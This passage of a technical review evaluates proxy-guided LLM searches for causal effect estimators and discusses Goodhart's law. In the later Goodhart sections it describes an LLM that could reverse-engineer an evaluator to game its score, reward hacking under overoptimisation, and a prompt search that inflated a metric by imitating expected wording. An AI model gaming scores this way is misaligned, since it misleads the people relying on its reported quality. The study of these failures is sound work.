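These errors are also larger than the seed's reported 1.225, which suggests that 100 iterations of search made the program worse. The comparison is inexact because the seed's figure comes from an account of a single truth-guided run, which doesn't specify whether the error was measured on the search replicates or the held-out ones. The final program's error in that account is 1.028, while the best held-out error in the main comparison is 0.858, so the two sets of figures may come from different data. A difference in replicates could perhaps explain why the best proxy-guided run's error was 23% above the seed's, but it is much less likely to explain why the average run's error was 66% above it.

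If the error did rise, the search could not have detected it. The search replaces its best program only when a new one scores higher on the proxy, so the program it returned scored at least as well as the seed on that measure. Wang and colleagues call ACIC 2016 the clearest failure among the four benchmarks.

### IHDP: mostly good runs and a few bad ones

The best proxy-guided run on IHDP had a √PEHE of 1.034, lower than any of the 12 truth-guided runs. The truth-guided search used the same quantity that the final test measures, but it tried about 100 programs, scored them on five replicates, and could easily miss a good idea. Another search could therefore do better.

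The program that the supplement presents as the best truth-guided one on IHDP still left room for improvement. It predicts outcomes with a blend of 70% boosted trees and 30% ridge regression, and it fits the treated group's imputed effects with a small neural network. It also lets the blending weight vary between infants by up to 0.05 either way, based on how far an infant's covariates lie from the average rather than on an estimate of the propensity. The program kept the seed's reversed weights. Because only 19% of the infants in IHDP received treatment, it gives about 80% of the weight to the effect model that relies on outcome predictions learned from the small treated group.

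The proxy-guided runs varied far more than the truth-guided runs, with a standard error about 15 times as large. If this is the usual standard error for 12 runs, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.1. Ten runs beat BART's error of 2.411, the lowest error was 1.034, and the mean was 1.632. With that standard deviation, at least one run must have ended above 3.5, and the ten runs that beat BART must have averaged below 1.3, which is better than the truth-guided mean of 1.392.

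On IHDP, the losses from proxy guidance were concentrated in a few runs. Most proxy-guided runs did at least as well as truth-guided ones, but two of the 12 failed to beat an off-the-shelf method, at least one of them by a wide margin. All 12 beat BART on ATE error, so even those two runs estimated the average effect well. Someone who looked only at the average effect would have missed that their estimates for individual infants were poor.

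The failures also raise the proxy-guided mean to about that of the seed, whose reported √PEHE was 1.613. The uncertainty about replicates matters even more here, because errors on IHDP vary greatly between replicates. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an estimator in a single prompt, its program averaged 1.86 over 50 replicates, with a standard error of 0.38. With the same variation, an average over 20 replicates would have a standard error of about 0.6.

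### LaLonde: the claim of three out of four

Wang and colleagues conclude that proxy-guided estimators outperformed the best baselines on three of the four benchmarks. This is true for IHDP and ACIC 2022, in both the average run and the best run. On the third, LaLonde, whether they outperformed the baselines depends on the error measure.

On √PEHE, eight of the 12 proxy-guided runs beat BART. The best run reached 0.693, compared with BART's 0.765. The runs averaged 0.754, which was better than BART by less than one standard error. On ATE error, even the best proxy-guided run was 13% worse than the strongest baseline.

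That baseline is the average outcome of treated people minus the average outcome of untreated people. The researchers acknowledge that their proxy-guided runs did not beat it, but the count of three out of four excludes it. Even among the 12 truth-guided runs, only two beat the baseline, and the truth-guided average was 0.009 worse than it. The proxy-guided average was 0.022 worse than the baseline, so the proxy accounts for somewhat more than half of that shortfall.

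The raw difference in means had a surprisingly small error on LaLonde. The prompt described strong selection bias, which should make that estimate far off. The small error suggests that confounding hardly distorted the average effect in these replicates. If so, LaLonde is a weak test of whether a proxy can guide a search to an estimator that corrects for confounding in the average effect.

The truth-guided search made its most complicated program here. The program takes 60% of its estimate from an X-learner and 40% from a model that minimises the R-loss, then shifts all the estimates equally so that their mean equals a doubly robust estimate of the average effect. The proxy uses the same kind of doubly robust average as its target, so the truth-guided search had found something that would also have scored well on the proxy.

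The claim also depends on the baselines, which were standard packages that Wang and colleagues did not tune for each benchmark. On IHDP, programs that three of the LLMs wrote from a single prompt had an average √PEHE between 1.86 and 2.02, lower than BART's 2.41, although on a different number of replicates, so beating the baseline there is a modest achievement. *Towards Automated Causal Effect Estimation with Self-Evolving AI*, a later version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the results with "estimated rewards" as competitive, and its abstract gives no new figures for them.

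### ACIC 2022: better without the truth?

ACIC 2022 imitates evaluations of large American health programmes that aim to reduce Medicare spending. *A General Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Estimating Population-Level and Conditional Causal Effects* (2025) describes simulated data on about 500 primary care practices over four years. The organisers generated 200 datasets from each of 17 processes. One process resembled a randomised trial. In the other 16, characteristics that affect spending also influenced which practices joined the programme.

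The truth-guided search made large gains here in its best runs. In the one the supplement follows, the seed had an RMSE of 33.1, and its 90% intervals contained the true effect only 40% of the time. Early changes added covariates and an adjustment for each practice's earlier spending, and by iteration 16 the RMSE was 27.1. The largest improvement came at iteration 22, when a candidate subtracted each practice's average pre-programme spending from its later spending and analysed only the difference, which reduced the RMSE to 18.5. At iteration 52 the search added a correction for practices whose spending was already rising or falling, which brought the RMSE to 15.3 and the interval coverage to exactly 90%.

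The final program works in this order:

1. For each practice, compute the average and the trend of spending before the programme, weighted by number of patients.
2. Subtract the earlier average from spending in each later year.
3. Choose the eight covariates that correlate most strongly with this change among untreated practices.
4. Use those practices to predict the change that would have happened without the programme.
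5. Average the gap between actual and predicted change over the treated practices, again weighting by patients.

For the interval, the program calculates the variance in two ways, keeps the larger, and widens the standard error by another 5%.

Across all 12 truth-guided runs, the median RMSE was 18.8 and the median coverage was 84%. The 58 human entries in the original competition had medians of 23.2 and 57%. The best evolved program had a lower RMSE than 51 of the 58. The comparison is not quite even, because the search could check every candidate against the true effects on 30 replicates, while the competitors had to estimate them. The proxy-guided runs were closer to the competitors' situation, and their average RMSE of 19.72 was also below the human median.

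These results do not show that the proxy was a better guide than the truth. The difference between the two averages, 2.86, is about as large as its standard error. The truth-guided median of 18.8 is well below the mean of 22.58, so a few poor runs account for much of that mean. The best truth-guided run and the comparison with human entries either favour truth guidance or leave the question open.

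The truth-guided score, too, rewards coverage near 90% as well as a low RMSE, and $\lambda=5$ gives coverage a lot of weight. At that setting, a program with an RMSE of 20 and coverage of 80% gets the same score as one with an RMSE of about 35 and coverage of 90%. Some truth-guided runs may therefore have ended with better intervals but less accurate estimates. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that results on ACIC 2022 changed little with $\lambda$.

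The published counts for this benchmark also conflict. Eight of the 12 truth-guided programs reportedly beat the human median of 23.2, but only half of them beat the baseline's 23.40, even though that threshold is easier. Until someone resolves this, the 13% advantage for proxy guidance is less reliable than the other figures in the table.

The prompt also wrongly told the LLM that the data came from a randomised trial. Only 200 of the competition's datasets resemble a trial, so the pool of 300 the researchers drew from must have included confounded ones. The description of the best evolved program mentions no propensity model, which fits what the LLM was told. In *A General Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Estimating Population-Level and Conditional Causal Effects*, adding an estimated propensity greatly improved the results in the 16 confounded settings. The prompt may therefore have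 caused the search to miss an improvement, whichever score was guiding it.

### What a user without the truth would get

The best proxy-guided runs have the most impressive figures in the table, but the researchers identified them by comparing all 12 runs on the true error, which requires knowing the true effects. A user with real data who ran the search 12 times would have only the proxy scores to choose by. Those scores cannot be compared across different values of $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ is part of the score and changes its scale. Among runs with the same $\lambda$, the program with the highest proxy score may not have the lowest true error.

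Someone who runs the search once should therefore expect a result like that of a randomly chosen run. That means a √PEHE of around 2.0 instead of 1.5 on ACIC 2016, and an RMSE of around 20 instead of 17 on ACIC 2022. On IHDP, the mean of 1.632 is misleading because few runs can have ended near it. The user would probably get a program with an error of about 1.2, but would have roughly a one in six chance of getting one worse than BART.

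The best truth-guided runs need similar caution, because the lowest of 12 results will look better than a typical one. On LaLonde, the best truth-guided run scored 0.598. If 12 scores were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the truth-guided runs, the lowest would average about 0.61. A headline figure that compares the best run of each kind therefore mostly compares the luckiest runs.

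A user could also skip the search and ask an LLM for an estimator directly. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested this on the ACIC 2016 competition in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*. They gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the competitors' instructions 20 times and ran each script on all 7,700 datasets, measuring the error in the estimated average effect on treated people. Three scripts failed to run, and eight did about as well as the middle of the original field. Two had errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome because of mistakes such as weighting the sample incorrectly.

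Even a rough proxy would reject a program as bad as those two, so proxy guidance gives some protection against gross mistakes. It helps less when the starting program is already sound. The seed on ACIC 2016 was a reasonable estimator, and the proxy-guided search seems to have made it worse.

A researcher with a single dataset also lacks the held-out replicates available in these experiments. If the search uses the same people whose effects the researcher then reports, the reported uncertainty may be too small. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated experiments with random treatment and no true effect. Eleven LLMs revised their analyses for ten rounds after seeing the estimated effect and its interval. Their final 95% intervals excluded zero 11.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of 5%. The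 rate was 7.5% for their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results.

He and colleagues reduced the rate to 6.8% by splitting each experiment into batches and fixing the analysis of each batch before revealing its outcomes, which could then influence only the analysis of later batches. Their LLMs were given the effect estimate itself and not a proxy score, so the distortion may differ in size in a search like InferenceEvolve. But the table of held-out errors cannot show this distortion, because every program in it was tested on fresh data.

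## How often does a proxy pick the wrong estimator from a fixed list?

A proxy-guided search can lose accuracy because the proxy picks a poor program from those the LLM has already written, or because its earlier picks led the LLM to write worse programs. Only the first problem can occur when choosing from a fixed list of existing estimators, so studies of that simpler task show how much error a proxy causes without any search.

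On a long list, missing the best estimator does little harm if the chosen one is nearly as good. The largest study therefore measures how much worse the chosen estimator is than the best one, rather than how often the choice is wrong.

### Choosing among 415 estimators

Mahajan and colleagues compared 34 proxies on 78 datasets. They took 75 from ACIC 2016, leaving out settings where the treatment effect hardly varies between people. They generated the other three with RealCause, which fits a generative model to real data and then simulates both potential outcomes for each person. Two of them are based on LaLonde's job training data, one with a comparison group from the CPS survey and the other with one from the PSID survey. The third, Twins, is based on records of twin births.

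On each dataset they trained 415 estimators of seven types. Four types end with a regression that predicts the effect from covariates, and the researchers tried 103 versions of that regression for each, from linear models to random forests. The other three types supplied one estimator each. Each proxy then chose from the list using separate validation data, and the researchers compared its choice with the best estimator on the list:

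$$\text{excess error}=\frac{\text{PEHE(chosen)}-\text{PEHE(best)}}{\text{PEHE(best)}}.$$

The table shows the average excess over 20 random seeds for seven of the proxies. PEHE here is the squared error, so an excess of 56% in PEHE is about 25% in √PEHE, and an excess of 400% is about 124%.

| Proxy | ACIC 2016 | LaLonde CPS | LaLonde PSID | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust T score | 56% | 16% | 41% | 32% |
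| T score (plug-in) | 56% | 16% | 42% | 31% |
| Doubly robust S score | 93% | 85% | 73% | 35% |
| S score (plug-in) | 95% | 90% | 74% | 29% |
| Simple weighted outcomes | 321% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| Matching | 360% | 23% | 50% | 38% |
| R score (the R-loss) | 400% | 83% | 67% | 60% |

Matching pairs each person with the most similar person in the other treatment group and uses the difference in their outcomes as the target. The T scores use separate outcome models for treated and untreated people, while the S scores use a single model for everyone, with treatment as an input. A single model's predictions can barely depend on treatment. This is a serious risk on LaLonde CPS, where only about 1% of people were treated. The S score's excess there was 90%, compared with 16% for the T score.

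The doubly robust scores did almost exactly as well as the plug-in scores with the same outcome models. This is surprising for the S versions, because the correction should have removed much of the error from a poor outcome model. One possible reason is that Mahajan and colleagues trained the proxies' models on the same validation data they used to compute the scores, and they describe no split into folds. Without that split, the correction can shrink towards zero. If this happened, the strong results for the doubly robust T score mostly reflect good outcome models and provide little evidence about the value of the correction.

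The worst choices came from scores based on policy value, the average outcome if everyone with a positive estimated effect received the treatment and nobody else did. On ACIC 2016, the simplest of these scores chose estimators whose excess error averaged about ten million times the best estimator's error. Only the sign of each estimate affects such a score, so an estimate of 1,000,000 counts the same as 2. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* recommends policy value as the main criterion for medical treatment rules, after clearly poor models are ruled out, because it comes closest to measuring patients' welfare. But Schuler, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects*, found that value scores generally selected worse estimators than the R-loss or a factual score did, even when policy value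 was the goal. They suggest that reducing each estimate to a yes or no discards too much information.

These results suggest that selection error could explain anything from a small part of InferenceEvolve's loss to all of it. On ACIC 2016, its proxy-guided programs had about twice the √PEHE of its truth-guided ones. Choosing from a fixed list with the doubly robust T score gave about 1.25 times the √PEHE of the best estimator, and choosing with the R score gave about 2.2 times. InferenceEvolve's proxy mixes a doubly robust pseudo-outcome with the R-loss, so either result could be the relevant comparison. The two experiments also used different simulation settings and reference points, so comparing them can't narrow the range.

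### Three remedies and what they gained

Mahajan and colleagues tried to improve the choice by tuning the nuisance models, by selecting in two stages, and by averaging several estimators.

They tuned the nuisance models with an automated tool that had 30 minutes to search over model types and settings. They credit this tuning for the strong performance of the T score, which had done poorly in earlier work that searched only small, hand-picked sets of settings. This is plausible, but they did not run the same score without the tuning, so the size of the gain is unknown. The gap between the T and S scores shows that the choice of outcome model matters a great deal.

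Two-level selection works as follows:

1. Group the estimators by type.
2. Within each type, choose one finalist with a score suited to that type, such as the R score for R-learners, which are estimators that minimise the R-loss.
3. Choose among the seven finalists with the proxy under test.

This improved the result in about 28.7% of the combinations of proxy and dataset. In the rest, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. On ACIC 2016, most of the benefit went to weak proxies. The excess fell from 1,302% to 64% for a doubly robust value score and from 360% to 176% for matching, but stayed at 56% for the doubly robust T score. On Twins, most proxies ended at about 21%, including the R score, which had started at 60%.

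The first stage helps a weak proxy because it can remove wildly wrong estimators before the proxy chooses. But on ACIC 2016, the R score's excess fell only from 400% to 388%. The same seven finalists included much better estimators, since the doubly robust T score had an excess of 56% when choosing from them. The R score's failure on this benchmark therefore wasn't only due to having too many estimators to choose from.

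For ensembling, the researchers averaged the seven finalists' estimates, giving exponentially more weight to those with better scores. This avoids relying entirely on the top-ranked estimator when several have nearly the same score. Ensembling reduced the doubly robust T score's excess on ACIC 2016 from 56% to 45%, or from about 25% to 20% in √PEHE, but did not change it on the other three datasets. Across all proxies and datasets, ensembling gave a statistically clear improvement over two-level selection in about 5.8% of cases.

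### When each kind of proxy works

An average over 75 simulation settings hides the conditions under which a proxy does well. Curth and van der Schaar therefore built a simulation in which they could change one condition at a time. They kept the real covariates from ACIC 2016 and wrote new formulas for the outcomes, with three adjustable features:

- Effect complexity: none, about 10% or about 30% of the covariates that enter the outcome formulas change the treatment effect.
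- Misspecification: the outcomes depend on yes-or-no versions of the covariates, such as whether a value is above a cut-off. The estimators and proxies receive either these versions or the original numbers. With the original numbers, a linear model can't reproduce the jumps at the cut-offs, but a tree can.
- Confounding: treatment is either random or depends on covariates that also affect the outcome.

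The ten candidates on the list combined five ways of estimating effects with two regression methods, ridge regression and boosted trees. By default, each experiment used 1,000 people to train the candidates, 500 to choose among them and 500 to measure the true error, with 20 random seeds.

No proxy was best in every setting. Pseudo-outcome scores did best overall, and the R-loss often came closest to the choices made with knowledge of the true effects. With confounding and a simple effect, the R-loss and the doubly robust score did much better than a factual score. When the effect was complex, the factual score tended to do better, especially on small, confounded datasets. A likely reason is that the extra models behind the other scores added more noise than information. Plug-in scores built on outcome predictions generally did worst.

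The simulation also confirmed that good outcome predictions and good effect estimates can conflict. Curth and van der Schaar limited the list to estimators that predict outcomes, so that they could compute the factual score for all of them. In some settings, selecting by pseudo-outcome scores still led to estimators with more accurate effect estimates but less accurate outcome predictions. Reweighting the factual score to correct for confounding made no difference.

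### Measuring congeniality bias

Curth and van der Schaar call a proxy's bias toward estimators built like itself "congeniality bias". The term comes from psychology, where it describes people's preference for information that agrees with what they already believe.

To measure this bias, they excluded every case in which a proxy chose the truly best candidate, since a correct choice is no evidence of bias. They then counted which types of candidate it chose in the remaining cases. If a proxy wrongly chose its own type much more often than an even spread would predict, they took this as a sign of bias.

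The bias was strongest for plug-in scores that use a single outcome model for everyone. It was also clear in a plug-in score built from an R-learner, and weaker in one built from a doubly robust learner. Pseudo-outcome scores had less of it overall, especially when they used linear models. Proxies also favoured candidates that used the same type of model, linear or tree-based, except for linear pseudo-outcome scores, which chose tree-based candidates more often.

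An even spread of mistakes across types is a questionable benchmark. When a noisy but unbiased proxy picks wrong, it will most often pick a close second, so its mistakes may cluster on one type. The comparison between proxies is more convincing because they were all tested on the same candidates, with the same near-ties.

A simple example shows why plug-in scores are more vulnerable. Suppose a training programme does nothing for people under 40 and raises everyone else's earnings by 2,000 dollars, and ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60. The best straight line through these effects rises from −500 dollars at age 20 to 2,500 at age 60. It is off by 500 dollars in root mean square terms. Now suppose the evaluator's effect model is linear and has learned this line:

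| Candidate | True √PEHE | Distance to the linear plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| Same straight line | 500 | 0 |
| Correct step at age 40 | 0 | 500 |

The plug-in score reverses the ranking. Using separate data to fit the evaluator's model doesn't help, because a linear model learns much the same line from any large sample.

A pseudo-outcome score has no final effect model, so no candidate can score better by sharing that model's shape. If the propensities are right, the doubly robust pseudo-outcomes average zero below age 40 and 2,000 above it, even when the outcome models are linear and wrong. The correct candidate therefore has the lower expected score. In the main simulation, the proxies' propensity model always had the right form, which may help explain why pseudo-outcome scores worked well even with badly misspecified outcome models. Some bias can remain when both the propensities and the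 outcome models are wrong, or when a candidate was trained on the same kind of pseudo-outcome.

### Why the studies disagree about the R-loss

The R-loss did well in Curth and van der Schaar's main simulation and badly in Mahajan and colleagues' study. Schuler and colleagues had earlier recommended it for general use. They ran 16 simulations 100 times each, eight of them with random treatment, and used 1,000 people each for training, choosing an estimator and testing. Their candidates were S-, T- and R-learners built from boosted trees or elastic nets, a type of regularised linear regression.

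Their detailed results are more mixed than the recommendation suggests. Selecting by R-loss gave the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, in six of the eight simulations with random treatment, but in only three of the eight without it. In the other simulations, its error was usually close to the lowest. In one confounded simulation, though, the estimators selected by R-loss had an average squared error of 1.986, compared with 0.020 for those selected by a plain factual score.

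The two studies disagree partly because they compared different proxies. Schuler and colleagues did not include the T score or the doubly robust pseudo-outcome score, the two kinds of proxy that did best on ACIC 2016 in Mahajan and colleagues' later study. But the missing proxies can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree about proxies they both included. The R-loss mostly beat matching and simple weighted outcomes in Schuler and colleagues' study, while both did better than the R-loss on all four groups of data in Mahajan and colleagues' study.

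The share of people who receive treatment also matters. When Curth and van der Schaar reduced it from 50% in their main simulation to 20%, R-learners became less accurate, particularly when effects varied a lot. Proxies also lost much of their advantage over the factual score in confounded data with simple effects. The imbalance is extreme on LaLonde CPS, where roughly 65 of the 6,470 people used for choosing were treated. With a propensity of 0.01, the R-loss multiplies an untreated person's estimated effect by 0.01 before comparing it with the outcome, so most of the information about the effect comes from the treated people.

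Imbalance is a weaker explanation on ACIC 2016, where 18% to 70% of people received treatment, depending on the setting. Curth and van der Schaar also tested their proxies on three settings from that benchmark, where the R-loss lost its lead but did about as well as the doubly robust score. The R-loss did worse on a version of IHDP with a simple effect, where its choices had 36% to 38% more error than the factual score's choices. The doubly robust score's choices had 1% to 7% more error than the factual score's, and the T score's had 15% to 21% less.

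The candidates also differed. Mahajan and colleagues' list contained 103 R-learners, many of them poor on ACIC 2016. The R-loss would do badly on such a list if it favoured R-learners, but it also chose poorly when all the candidates were of one type. When they were all R-learners, its choices had an excess error of 635% on ACIC 2016, compared with 426% for the doubly robust T score.

How the researchers fitted the nuisance models may matter more. Both studies that favoured the R-loss predicted each person's outcome and propensity with models trained without that person's data. Mahajan and colleagues describe no such step, and skipping it would especially harm the R-loss. In the earlier example, the treated person with an outcome of 10 had an R-loss pseudo-outcome of 5.5, based on a predicted outcome of 5.6. If the model was trained on this person's data and predicts 9.5, the pseudo-outcome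 falls to about 0.6. When this happens across the whole dataset, the R-loss favours estimators whose effects are too close to zero. Repeating the ACIC 2016 experiment with separate folds would show how much of the disagreement this explains.

Automated tuning probably explains less. It could have helped the T score overtake the R-loss, but it doesn't explain why the R-loss did so badly, because Mahajan and colleagues tuned the R-loss's models too.

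InferenceEvolve gives the R-loss a weight of 0.2. The results on IHDP and ACIC 2016 are more relevant to InferenceEvolve than those from simulations with equal groups, and they give little reason to expect the R-loss to improve on a doubly robust pseudo-outcome there.

### Selection methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers examine whether the data justify choosing a single winner. The method in Guo and Gao (2025), *Trustworthy Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, returns a set of estimators that should contain the best one with a chosen probability. For each candidate, it estimates the candidate's squared error minus each rival's. It then averages these differences, with most of the weight on the strongest rivals, and drops the candidate if the average is clearly above zero.

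They tested this on seven causal forests that they had deliberately made similar, and allowed the set to miss the best forest up to 10% of the time. Over 100 repetitions, the set missed it 2% of the time on ACIC 2016, 4% on IHDP and 2% on Twins. The set also contained an average of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.50 forests that were not the best, respectively. When forests nearly tie for best, this method returns two or more of them instead of hiding the near-tie by picking a single winner.

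The weighting matters most for long lists. A simpler method compares each candidate with all its rivals and drops it if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. That threshold must rise with the number of rivals to keep the error rate at 10%. If the comparisons were independent, it would be 1.28 standard errors for one rival, 2.11 for six and 3.48 for 414. A long list of poor rivals therefore makes it harder to rule out a mediocre candidate. When Guo and Gao increased the list from three forests to seven, the number of wrong forests in the set grew under the simpler methods but hardly changed under theirs.

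Guo and colleagues address errors in the outcome models. An evaluator typically fits each of these models to one treatment group and applies it to everyone, so the model may have to predict outcomes for people unlike those it was fitted to. Guo and colleagues fit the models with weights chosen so that small errors in the estimated propensities have little effect on the comparison between two estimators. In large samples, the comparison then has valid confidence intervals even if the outcome models have the wrong form, as long as the propensity model is accurate enough.

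*Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) gives a procedure for choosing between two versions of the causal forest. An "honest" forest uses one part of the data to divide people into groups and another to estimate the effect in each group, while an adaptive forest uses the same data for both. The procedure first tests whether either forest can detect differences in effect between people, and leaves out the dataset if neither can. On 200 ACIC datasets with no such differences, the test falsely detected them 1.5% of the time for each forest. The procedure then keeps the honest forest unless there is strong evidence for the adaptive one. Honest forests should do better when the signal is weak, which is also when a comparison based on observed data is least reliable.

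These methods protect a user better than taking the top score, but they need the candidates to be kept separate from the data used to compare them. Guo and Gao found that their own method missed the best estimator too often when they reused data carelessly between the nuisance models and the weights. *Structure-Adaptive Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Kernel Methods* gives an error guarantee for its final choice, but the guarantee requires training the candidates on only a third of the data. A search that scores each new program on the same data and uses the result to write the next one lacks this separation.

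## Why does searching against a proxy widen the gap?

A candidate can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the proxy overestimates its quality. Keeping the top scorers therefore selects for both quality and error, and the more candidates a search tries, the larger the errors it can find. Depending on the kind of error, further search may improve the true objective by less than it improves the score, leave it unchanged, or make it worse.

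### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that raises the score. For example, a program that overstates the effect of job training by 1,000 dollars may score best on a small dataset because that sample's pseudo-outcomes happen to be too high. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact proxy.

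In the extremal variant, the proxy correlates with the goal among ordinary candidates but not among those with extreme scores. One cause is that the proxy relies on a simplified model. For example, an evaluator with linear outcome models may rank crude programs correctly because their errors are much larger than its own, but among nearly correct programs, its own errors decide the ranking. Another cause is a change of regime, where the relationship between proxy and goal is different beyond a certain score.

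The causal variant occurs when someone improves the proxy without changing what made it track the goal. For example, estimators that adjust for the right covariates may predict outcomes and estimate effects more accurately. If an LLM improves the outcome predictions only by tuning a regression, the effect estimates may not improve.

In the adversarial variant, another agent has different goals. An LLM would be such an agent if it worked out how the evaluator builds its pseudo-outcomes and wrote a program to reproduce them. The prompts Wang and colleagues published for InferenceEvolve give the formula for the truth-guided score and don't mention the proxy, so the LLM is less likely to do this deliberately. But a search can arrive at such a program by trial and error.

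*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because ordinary noise makes a proxy less useful without making its relationship to the true objective collapse.

### What noise alone can do

Suppose that the proxy score $M$ and the true quality $G$ of candidates follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. Put both on a scale where the average candidate has a value of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Then

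$$G=rM+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ averages zero and is independent of $M$. A candidate with a proxy score of $m$ has an expected true quality of $rm$. The highest of 100 independent scores averages about 2.5, so the candidate with the best proxy score has an expected true quality of $2.5r$.

| Number of candidates | Proxy score of the winner | True quality if $r=0.97$ | True quality if $r=0.5$ |
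|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 1.62 |

With more candidates, the gap between the second column and the true quality widens, but the true quality still rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to deal with because Bayes' rule gives the right discount, which here means multiplying the winner's score by $r$.

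The table's two correlations are the ones Wang and colleagues report between the proxy and true scores of final programs, 0.97 on IHDP and 0.50 on ACIC 2016. They also report 0.77 on LaLonde. These estimates are very rough because they come from four runs on IHDP, four on LaLonde and three on ACIC 2016, and one of the ACIC 2016 runs used a modified proxy. With four runs, a standard 95% interval around 0.97 extends down to about 0.13. The correlations are also calculated across final programs from different runs, and the correlation among the 100 candidates within a run could be quite different.

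Even so, the calculation shows why noise does not easily explain the ACIC 2016 result, where the proxy-guided search apparently returned programs worse than its seed. Normal noise reduces the expected gain over an average candidate but never makes it negative. It could explain a result worse than the seed only if the seed was far better than most of the programs the LLM wrote. At $r=0.5$, the seed would have to be more than 1.25 standard deviations better than the average candidate, and its proxy score would have to understate that advantage.

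### When true quality peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when selection goes too far. They studied reward models, which score an LLM's answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of humans, to supply the "true" score. This larger model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of the comparisons.

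They then optimised an LLM's answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the LLM writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the LLM so that its answers score higher on the proxy. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

For best-of-n, this formula fitted the true score:

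$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d^2=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The quantity $d$ measures how far selection has shifted the answers away from what the LLM would normally write. The true score at first rises at a rate of $\alpha$, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$. The formula, chosen using values of $n$ up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $R=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$.

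Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true score peaked later and higher. More training data generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger LLM improved less under optimisation than a smaller one, but the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of LLM, so this last result is tentative.

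They also derived the result for normal noise and concluded that such noise couldn't produce a peak. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to score length highly. Selection then produces answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same mechanism more generally, saying that strong optimisation leads to kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

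A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the reversal easy to calculate. An LLM can produce three outputs:

| Output | How often it occurs | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly ranks the two common outputs, and over all outputs its correlation with true quality is 0.88. But the bad output has the highest proxy score, so it wins whenever it turns up. Best-of-n selection then has these average results:

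| Number of candidates | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Selecting from four candidates mostly weeds out mediocre outputs, but a set of 100 includes the bad output 87% of the time, and selecting from it gives a far worse result than picking at random. A high correlation between the proxy and true quality among typical candidates is therefore weak evidence that the top-scoring candidate is good. For this reason, *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies how true quality varies with a candidate's rank on the proxy instead of relying on the size of the score.

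El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome also depends on the tail of the difference between goal and measure, meaning how often very large errors occur. If such errors are common enough, the top scorer ranks first because of its error, and further optimisation does nothing for the goal. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law; in the strong form, further optimisation does harm. In the worst case, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

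Best-of-n sampling offers some protection because it only chooses among answers the LLM already produces. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of rewards, the average reward under best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of $\log n$. This rules out the most severe failures, which can occur under reinforcement learning even with a penalty for moving away from the original LLM, but it doesn't rule out a fall like the one in the table.

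Similar problems occur when LLMs use extra computation to search for an answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers grew. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the highest scoring ones. It attributes the harm from extra search to overestimation, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) points out that safeguards against these problems can also prevent a search from finding outstanding answers when the score is informative.

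Searching against a proxy does not always reduce true performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overrates every candidate by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. With an imperfect proxy, true performance can improve steadily, peak and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The paper also describes a search over prompts in which one change raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

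### Building on earlier winners

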